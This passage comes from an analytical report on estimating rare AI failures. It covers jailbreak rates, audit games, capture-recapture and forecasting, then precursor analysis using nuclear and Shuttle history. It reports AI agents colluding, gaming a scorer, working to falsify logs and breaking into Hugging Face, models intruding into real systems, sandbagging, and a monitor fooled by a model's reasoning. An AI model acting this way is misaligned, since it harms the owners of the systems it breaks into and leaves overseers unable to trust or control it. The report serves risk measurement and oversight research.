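A clean retest needs a stated failure rate, which developers have seldom given. According to FAR.AI's announcement, they usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's account of the model's safety testing, says the company released the model with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which only compares the safeguards with the company's earlier ones.

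OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Timm and colleagues later found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 with their fixed attacks. The updates may have worked, or AISI's experts may have been better at finding weaknesses than FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks. AISI would have to repeat its own test on the final version to settle the question.

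Attackers' hours were estimated for two tests of Anthropic's filters. In the first, the company invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it opened a revised version to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 conversations. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

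If the rule of three is applied to hours instead of attempts, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours gives an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours. The public test produced one in 3,700 hours, well within that bound. The later success is therefore consistent with the first result, but it shows that anyone who took that result as proof that no universal jailbreak existed was too optimistic. The comparison is imperfect because the company had changed the filters before the public test to block fewer harmless requests.

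The public test also shows that a hit rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Four successes amount to 1.2% of the participants but about one in 75,000 conversations. A company wanting to reassure people would quote the second figure, and a critic would quote the first. Before the test begins, a developer should therefore specify what it will count as an attempt, how skilled the attackers will be and how much time they will have. The design of the attacks also matters, and in November 2026 AISI published a case study of how the choice of attack strategy can make tests of AI monitoring systems misleading.

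### Faults that somebody planted

When a red team finds no faults, the system may have none, or the team may have missed them. One way to estimate how many a team misses is to plant faults, as SaferAI did in its ransomware model, and count how many the team finds. Suppose a developer plants four faults in a system, and the team finds three of them along with six genuine ones. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about three quarters of the genuine faults too. The estimated number of genuine faults is then 6/0.75 = 8, so the team has missed about two.

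Four planted faults are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding three of four is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 99%, which puts the number of genuine faults between 6 and about 31. The planted faults may also be easier to find than the genuine ones, which would make the estimate of how many genuine faults the auditors missed too low.

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues applied the idea to an AI model's goals. They trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system that developers use to train models. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth was the only one that could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data.

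Three of the four teams succeeded, but they were all looking for the same fault, so the result does not show what share of different faults a team would find. The fourth team's failure matters for outside evaluators, who often have no more access than that team had. A goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model may also be easier or harder to detect than one that arises by accident. The game tests whether auditors can find this kind of goal, so it helps interpret an audit that finds nothing, but it is weak evidence about how often real models have such goals.

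Auditors did worse in a newer game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell these apart from the honest ones. Without the honest models, auditors could have got a perfect score by accusing every model.

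### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

An investigator can also estimate the number of missed flaws without planting any, by comparing the flaws two teams find. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws in a safeguard and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. Its 15 flaws should then be about half of the total:

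total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be from 25 to about 36, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a safeguard has 10 obvious flaws, which both teams always find, and 100 obscure ones, of which the first team finds 10 and the second finds 5. The teams would report 20 and 15 flaws, typically with 10 or 11 in common, because they would share an average of only 0.5 obscure flaws by chance. The formula would again give a total of about 30 instead of 110, so the developer would expect five undiscovered flaws when there were about 85.

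Red teams that use the same published methods are likely to make this mistake. Across the two weaker models, Timm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between where random candidates did best and where expert-guided candidates did best. They concluded that the experts were mostly exploiting the same weak points more effectively. Comparing the two sets of results would therefore reveal little about weaknesses that neither method can reach.

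The formula will instead give far too high a total if one team looks only at biology and the other mainly at cyberattacks, because they will find few flaws in common. An investigator should have both teams search the same areas with different methods, and decide beforehand when two similar jailbreaks count as one flaw.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A test with a few thousand queries may miss a failure that appears when a model answers millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. Their method uses this chance, which the researchers can often calculate directly from the model's probabilities for each word.

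The researchers rank the test queries by their chance of producing a harmful answer and look at how that chance rises towards the top of the ranking. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10⁶ for the most dangerous query in 100 and 1 in 10⁴ for the most dangerous in 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers assume that it falls by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in queries. The exponent would then be 2.67 for 10,000 queries (a chance of about 1 in 460) and 1.78 for 100,000 (about 1 in 60). In practice, they fit the trend to the ten most dangerous test queries.

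They checked their forecasts against much larger sets of queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. For comparison, they fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the test queries, not just the most dangerous ones. The errors below are in factors of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Average error, new method | Average error, bell curve |
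|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm from the most dangerous query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set level of danger | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who relied on one forecast would usually be within a factor of ten of the truth but would occasionally be wrong by a factor of thousands.

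The bell curve was biased towards optimism, underestimating the most dangerous query 72% of the time. The new method underestimated it 34% of the time, so it leaned towards pessimism. Jones and colleagues call underestimates the more dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of security.

The forecasts also cover risks that come from the number of queries rather than from any single query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. A red team that looked only for a reliable jailbreak would miss this risk.

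Most of these tests calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that signals useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error for the most dangerous instructions was five percentage points, but a model's choice in a written question may not match what it would do when it can act.

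The largest sets of queries were at most a thousand times the size of the test samples, while companies' models answer billions of queries. Small errors in the trend grow as the forecast extends further. The method also assumes that users after release send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and that attackers do not learn from the model's answers. If attackers do adapt, the forecast will probably be too optimistic, and the rule of three fails for the same reason.

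Researchers could check such forecasts more easily if they could produce realistic examples of rare failures on demand. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for this and finds that no earlier training method beats the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them. Jones and colleagues propose continuing the measurements after release, so that a developer could track the most dangerous queries from real users and revise the forecast before one of them succeeds.

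## Near misses and records without accidents

A developer that monitors its models after release will collect near misses, which are events that moved toward serious harm but stopped short of it. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so an investigator can count them even when no disaster has happened. Nuclear engineers have used them since 1979 to estimate the rate of very rare reactor accidents, and those estimates have since been tested against decades of reactor operation.

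### Turning near misses into a rate

In precursor analysis, an analyst lists the near misses in a record and estimates the probability that each would have become a disaster. The analyst then adds up these conditional probabilities and divides the total by the operating time.

Suppose 50 reactors run for ten years, or 500 reactor-years, without damage to any reactor's core, the part that holds the fuel. In that time, storms cut off a plant's outside power three times, emergency pumps fail twice, and a fire once knocks out most of a plant's cooling. A power cut damages the core only if the backup generators fail (a 1 in 20 chance) and the operators run out of time to restore power (1 in 50), so each power cut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core.

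| Near miss | Number | Chance that each would damage the core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Failed emergency pumps | 2 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Fire | 1 | 4% | 4.0% |
| All | 6 | | 5.3% |

Dividing 5.3% by 500 gives about one damaged core in 9,400 reactor-years. The rule of three, applied to the absence of accidents alone, would show only that the rate is probably below one in 170 reactor-years.

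The analyst still has to judge how each near miss might have ended, and that judgment can be biased. The fire accounts for three quarters of the total. If its true probability were 40% instead of 4%, the true total would be almost eight times the estimate. The analyst also multiplied the chance of flooded generators by the chance that operators couldn't reach them, as if the two were unrelated. If one storm can cause both, the power cuts are more dangerous than the table shows.

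### Two estimates of reactor risk

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first detailed, full-scope calculation of the risk from nuclear power. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review group later advised the commission to analyse real events in the same way, and the commission started in the summer of 1979, shortly after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had lost cooling and damaged its core.

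Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, searched about 19,400 reports that US plants filed for 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors, 52 of which had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. Together, the precursors implied 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure for core melt. Some of the gap exists because a core can suffer severe damage without melting.

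The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plant operators had founded after Three Mile Island, reanalysed the main precursors and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high. According to Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, INPO thought the study had used generic diagrams that did not match the plants' equipment, had given operators too little credit for improvising, and had counted some failures that did not matter. But INPO's own estimate was also lower because it counted the additional reactor-years up to 1982 without the near misses from those years, and assumed that the repairs after Three Mile Island would work. After reviewing the criticism, the commission's contractors reduced their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000.

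Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the original estimate. A record that ends soon after an accident tends to overstate the rate, and this one ended in the year of the accident. William Cottrell, who directed the centre responsible for the work, wrote in the preface that the figure could be two or three times too low or ten to a hundred times too high.

The table compares these estimates with later evidence. The figure for 1980–81 comes from *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004). The US record comes from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), and the worldwide record comes from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

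| Basis | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|
| 1975 study (core melt) | 20,000 |
| 1982 precursor study | 220 to 590 |
| The same after INPO's correction | 6,700 to 17,600 |
| Precursors from 1980–81 | 6,250 |
| US record (one accident) | 3,840 |
| World record (three accidents) | 5,000 |

If the 1975 figure had been right, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would have been about 17%, so the US record alone does not refute it. The chance of three or more accidents in the world's 15,000 reactor-years would have been only about 4%, which suggests that the study underestimated the risk by a factor of about four. But the world record includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the study did not cover, and Siu and colleagues object to pooling such different reactors. They point out that risk estimates differ more than tenfold even among US plants.

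The 1982 estimate did worse as a forecast. Even its lower figure implies six or seven accidents in the US record, but there has been only one. It may have been more accurate for the 1970s, because operators changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island. The estimate from the 1980–81 precursors was much lower and fits the later record well, but those two years had so few serious near misses that Minogue would not say how much safer the plants had become.

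According to Siu and colleagues, the experts behind early risk studies overestimated how often the events that start an accident would occur. The 1975 study's main omissions concerned what could happen after such an event. Benjamin and colleagues attribute Three Mile Island mainly to inadequate control-room instruments, which the study had left out, and Chernobyl to mistaken actions by operators of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. Checking the study's individual failure rates would therefore not have revealed that its total was too optimistic.

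### The Shuttle's first 25 flights

NASA's Space Shuttle is a second case in which later analysts could check early estimates. collectSPACE reports that when the Shuttle began flying, managers put the chance of losing one at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Thirty years later, NASA used what it had learned to reconstruct the risk of the early flights. It estimated 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*'s fatal flight in January 1986. Benjamin and colleagues used a version of the reconstruction in which the risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. They also cite two early risk analyses, by Wiggins and by Weatherwax.

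| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| NASA's reconstruction | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 94% |

The loss of *Challenger* is strong evidence that the managers were too optimistic, but it provides little evidence about whether the engineers' figure or the reconstruction is more accurate. The reconstruction is also a model rather than a count of accidents, and the people who built it knew how both of the Shuttle's fatal accidents had happened. In total, the Shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in the loss of the vehicle.

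Benjamin and colleagues removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents and recalculated the risk. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the reconstructed risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. For three families of uncrewed rockets, they estimate that the initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes in the first, about three times in the second, and about equal to it in the third. They suggest adding a margin for unknown causes to the estimated risk of any new system. The margin is about four times the known risk when a hierarchical organisation develops new technology under significant time pressure and treats cost or schedule as at least as important as safety.

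An AI company that fitted this description and estimated its listed risks at 0.1% would therefore report 0.5%. The factor of five is a rough guide at best, because it comes mostly from spaceflight, where engineers removed faults from one design over many flights. AI companies replace their models every few months.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after major events such as the two accidents, when engineers could see what was driving it. If this reconstruction of the risk is right, the Shuttle had only a 7% chance of completing 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was lost.

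### How a near miss can reassure

Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier Shuttle flights before the same fault destroyed *Challenger*. Managers could take this damage as a sign either that the seals were failing or that the Shuttle could survive it.

The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that people tend to favor the second interpretation. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. They rated a manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission had gone well, and much more highly than one whose mission had failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, people who learned that a planetary rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive it through another storm.

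A near miss is easy to misread because it does contain some good news. Suppose a developer relies on a filter and, behind it, a human reviewer. She thinks the filter misses 1 attack in 1,000. She thinks the reviewer is equally likely to miss 1% or 50% of the attacks that get through, so her average estimate is 25.5%. Then an attack gets past the filter and the reviewer catches it. This makes it more likely that the reviewer is good, and her estimate of the reviewer's miss rate falls to about 17.5%.

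If she stops there, the near miss has lowered her estimate of the risk by a third. But suppose she also concludes from the breach that the filter misses 1 attack in 100. Her estimate of the chance that an attack will get past both then rises from 0.026% to 0.175%, almost sevenfold.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents set up a message board and used it to help each other cheat, although OpenAI had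 meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. The staff may have had good reasons, but Dillon and Tinsley's results would predict this kind of decision after a warning that had led to no visible harm.

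Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, listed five things she had misjudged before the investigation began. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, not hundreds working together. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other were probably garbled, and that the agents were trying to steal the answers. She was also surprised that agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that they worked on ways to falsify their action logs.

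Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the attack should not have surprised anyone. In AISI's tests, models had already broken into realistic simulations of company networks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

These views are compatible because they concern different questions. Epoch AI thinks the evidence showed that the models were able to carry out such an attack. Cotra was mostly surprised by what the agents used their abilities for and how they organised themselves. A forecaster could have been right about the models' abilities and much too optimistic about their behaviour.

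Neither view is a forecast that has been scored against outcomes. Epoch AI published its argument a day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so hindsight could have made the evidence look clearer than it had been. Forecasters in an earlier Epoch AI survey had underestimated AI's 2025 score on a hacking test by 20 points. Cotra's five errors were all optimistic, but they come from a single event, and a list of surprises from a severe incident will mostly contain things that were worse than expected.

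### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure describes a distance, so it can't be used as the conditional probability that precursor analysis requires for a near miss. That probability is the share of incidents like this one that would end in a takeover, and it could be high or low even if the incident was more than halfway there.

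A conditional probability would have to include every step in her account of how a takeover could happen. Agents would have to want to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, be able to set one up, and avoid discovery. They would then have to gain control of the company's work on new models and use that control to gain power over governments. If each of these five steps had a 90% chance once the previous one had happened, the combined probability would be 59%. At 50% each it would be 3%, and at 10% each it would be 0.001%. For the combined probability to exceed 50%, the steps would need an average chance of about 87%.

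Precursor analysis also covers how this event could have ended, given the agents and safeguards that existed in July. Cotra expects agents to be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation within about six months, which implies that they probably could not do so in July. The conditional probability for July might therefore be tiny even if she is right about the danger ahead. Adding such a probability to a total and dividing that total by operating time makes sense for reactors that stay much the same from year to year. AI models improve every few months, so the incident may matter mainly for what it reveals about the next models.

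Investigators can sometimes rerun a near miss involving AI, which they can't do with a reactor. Anthropic did this after its own models intruded into outside systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. One research model attacked real systems and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Reruns like these measure one step of the conditional probability that investigators would otherwise have to estimate by judgment.

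Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious intrusion, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems. Reruns also don't show how likely the later steps towards a catastrophe are.

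### Counts without a denominator

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where these incidents came from.

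| Source | Incidents | How METR obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 | Picked as the most interesting from a larger number |
| Anthropic's reports on three models | 21 | Published by the company |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Published by the company |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | Shared anonymously |

Nobody can calculate a rate from these 44 incidents because nobody has published how many hours the agents worked or how many tasks they did. The list also doesn't show which company's agents behave worst. Anthropic's reports supplied seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's post, but a company that investigates and publishes more will contribute more incidents. METR had also allowed participants to withdraw from its assessment silently, so a company with an embarrassing record could have left.

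By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched that period more thoroughly.

METR graded each incident by how far the agent overstepped and how hard it tried to hide this, using tiers based on how much oversight would have caught or stopped it. These grades help rank the incidents, but they are not the probabilities of catastrophe that a precursor analysis would need for each one. A single large probability could determine the result of such an analysis. If 43 incidents each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe and the remaining one had a 1% chance, that one would account for more than 99% of the summed probability.

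The list also contains only incidents that somebody noticed. METR found that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, but that doesn't show it would catch incidents missing from the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

The number of intrusions Anthropic found in its own records depended on which transcripts it searched. In July 2026 it announced that it had found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

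Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. An analyst would instead want the share of hacking tests with accidental internet access in which a model attacked a real system, but Anthropic has not said how many such tests there were.

The larger scan found all four known incidents, so it probably detects at least 47% of similar incidents, by the exact bound for small samples. It could still miss an incident that misleads the reviewer. In an Anthropic test, a new monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The scan's reviewer was also a version of Claude, so it might share this weakness.

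The nuclear programme had better records to work from. US law requires plants to report every failure of a safety function, and the commission keeps an inspector at each plant, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". But he warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's results, because the criteria for choosing precursors and the risk models kept changing. METR's grades could have the same problem if a different AI model assigns them each year.

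AI companies face weaker rules. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. But three of the four kinds of incident in the California law involve actual death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most near misses would go unreported under these definitions. For precursor analysis, companies would also have to report milder failures and how much their agents had been used. METR has asked them to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

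### Weeks without an incident

An assessor may take a lack of reported incidents as evidence of safety. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from early 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It said its confidence was based partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities.

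A month without a reported incident is stronger evidence of safety when incidents are more likely to become known. Suppose a reviewer gives a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and thinks a dangerous model would have a 50% chance of causing a major incident in its first month. If 90% of major incidents become known within the month, a month with no reports lowers the reviewer's estimate from 10% to 5.8%. If only 10% become known, the estimate falls only to 9.5%. If a dangerous model would wait for a better opportunity, the estimate stays at 10%.

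An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the fourth intrusion that Anthropic found in August. In January 2026, the model was unable to abort its exercise and broke into outside parties' systems. METR's statement about public use is still correct as far as anyone knows, because this intrusion took place in a test before release. The test lacked the usual safeguards against hacking, and the model had instructions to attack a target.

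The intrusion shows that models could behave more recklessly than Anthropic's earlier testing had revealed, but it does not refute the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Across the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, although it has studied the January case less closely than the others.

The intrusion mainly weakens the inference from "nobody has reported an incident" to "no incident has happened". When METR wrote its review, Anthropic's files already contained evidence of a break-in by a version of the same model, but Anthropic did not find it for about seven months. A few weeks without a reported incident inside a company is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. A lack of reported incidents in public use is somewhat stronger evidence, because millions of users and outside security teams may notice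 harm that the developer misses.

The Hugging Face attack also came to light slowly, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic actions and OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

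These delays make recent months look safer than they were. If a company has two serious incidents a month and takes six months to find half of them, its count for the past six months will always be too low, even if its agents are no safer than before. An assessor should compare months by counting the incidents found within the same length of time after each one.

### Disasters that leave no observers

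Even perfect detection could not produce a record of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Suppose 1,000 worlds adopt a technology that has a 10% chance each year of killing everyone. After ten years, about 349 worlds still have inhabitants, and their historians all record ten years without extinction. In another 1,000 worlds the yearly chance is 0.01%, and historians in 999 of them record the same thing. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow".

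Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think they learn nothing from the ten years, since nobody would have been left to record a catastrophe. Others think that a person who was alive at the start and considered both rates equally likely should now think the lower rate almost three times as likely as the higher one, because she had a much better chance of surviving under it. The second view seems more plausible for AI, since the people judging the risk were alive before the technology existed. The first is stronger for asteroids and other ancient dangers, because an extinction long ago would have prevented today's observers from being born.

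Near misses leave observers, so records of them can partly make up for missing base rates. But survivors' records undercount the most dangerous ones. If a type of event has a probability *c* of killing everyone, it will appear in survivors' records at only (1 − *c*) times its true rate. The difference is negligible when *c* is 0.1%, but when *c* is 50%, the records show half the true rate, and a precursor analysis based on them would put the risk from those events at half its real value.

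## Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Developers judge whether a new model has reached a capability threshold before they release it, when near misses have not had time to accumulate. This judgment helps determine which safeguards the model gets. It combines a belief about the model with a decision about how much risk to accept, so an investigator looking for bias has to separate the two.

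### From test scores to yes or no

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with different safeguards, describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Staff run automated tests, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and teams attempt weapons-related planning tasks with its assistance. Specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

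No single score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. For known biological weapons, Anthropic had set a cutoff of 0.80 on two virology tasks, and Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one and 0.91 on the other. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.56, compared with an expert average of 0.221. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run, it succeeded for two of ten pathogens, but even the cutoff for "low concern" required all ten. Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the threshold, as it now does with strong models "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

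Anthropic used to name its tests in advance. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, it stopped in October 2024 and instead required an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. It made the change because tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or give a warning too early. But outsiders can no longer check a verdict by comparing a score with a cutoff set beforehand.

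An argument that a model is below a capability threshold can fail even if the model is harmless. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for them.

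As a rule, "cannot rule out" means that an unresolved case counts as a yes. The phrase does not specify how unlikely a crossing must be before the company may rule it out. A company that requires 99% certainty that the model has not crossed the threshold acts on any chance above 1%, but requiring only 80% certainty raises that cutoff to 20%.

Other developers have made similar decisions. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Google DeepMind sets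 an alert line below each threshold. In spring 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert line for help with cyberattacks but not the threshold, and it sped up work on safeguards in case a later version crossed the threshold.

### When a 5% chance is enough

None of these decisions shows that the company thought a crossing likely. Suppose *p* is the probability that a model has crossed, *M* is the cost of missing a crossing, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. On average, leaving the safeguards off costs *pM* and adding them costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Adding them is therefore better when

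*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a company should add safeguards when the probability of a crossing is above 1/20, or 5%. A company that estimates a 6% probability should add them, even though it thinks the model has probably not crossed the threshold. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the cut-off rises to about 9.5%.

A company that follows this rule will raise many false alarms. Suppose it gives each of 20 models a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold and adds safeguards to them all. If its probabilities are right, about 18 will be false alarms, for a total loss of 18 units. Without safeguards, it would have missed about two crossings and lost 38 units. The company's beliefs and decisions were both correct, even though a critic who counted 18 false alarms would call it pessimistic.

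### What would show a pessimistic belief

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study how observers tell a faint signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from noise. The theory can also describe how an assessor judges whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose the evidence about each model adds up to a single number. Among models that have not crossed the threshold, this number follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among models that have, the curve has the same width but an average of *d*′. The assessor says "crossed" whenever the number exceeds a cut-off, *k*.

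A larger *d*′ means a more accurate assessor, and a lower *k* means a more cautious one. Both can be calculated from the assessor's detection rate *D* (the share of crossed models that she flags) and false-alarm rate *A* (the share of other models that she flags):

*d*′ = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*A*) and *k* = −*z*(*A*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(84%) is about 1, because 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the average. The table shows three assessors who each judged the same 200 models, half of which had crossed the threshold.

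| Assessor | Flagged, of 100 that had crossed | Flagged, of 100 that had not | Total flagged | Accuracy (*d*′) | Cut-off (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | 84 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Osei | 98 | 50 | 148 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Park | 89 | 59 | 148 | 1 | −0.2 |

Osei and Park each flag 148 models. An investigator who sees only these totals cannot tell Osei and Park apart, and both look more pessimistic than Nolan. Once the investigator learns which models had actually crossed the threshold, they can see that Osei is as accurate as Nolan but more cautious, while Park is worse at distinguishing models that crossed from those that did not.

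Even then, Osei's low cut-off may reflect how bad she considers a missed crossing rather than pessimistic beliefs. Since half of the models have crossed, a model exactly at her cut-off has a 12% chance of having done so. That cut-off is right if a missed crossing is 7.4 times as bad as a false alarm. But she would choose the same cut-off if she considered the two errors equally bad and wrongly believed that 88% of models had crossed. To find out which explanation is right, the investigator has to ask her how likely each model is to have crossed before she decides, and then check whether those probabilities are calibrated.

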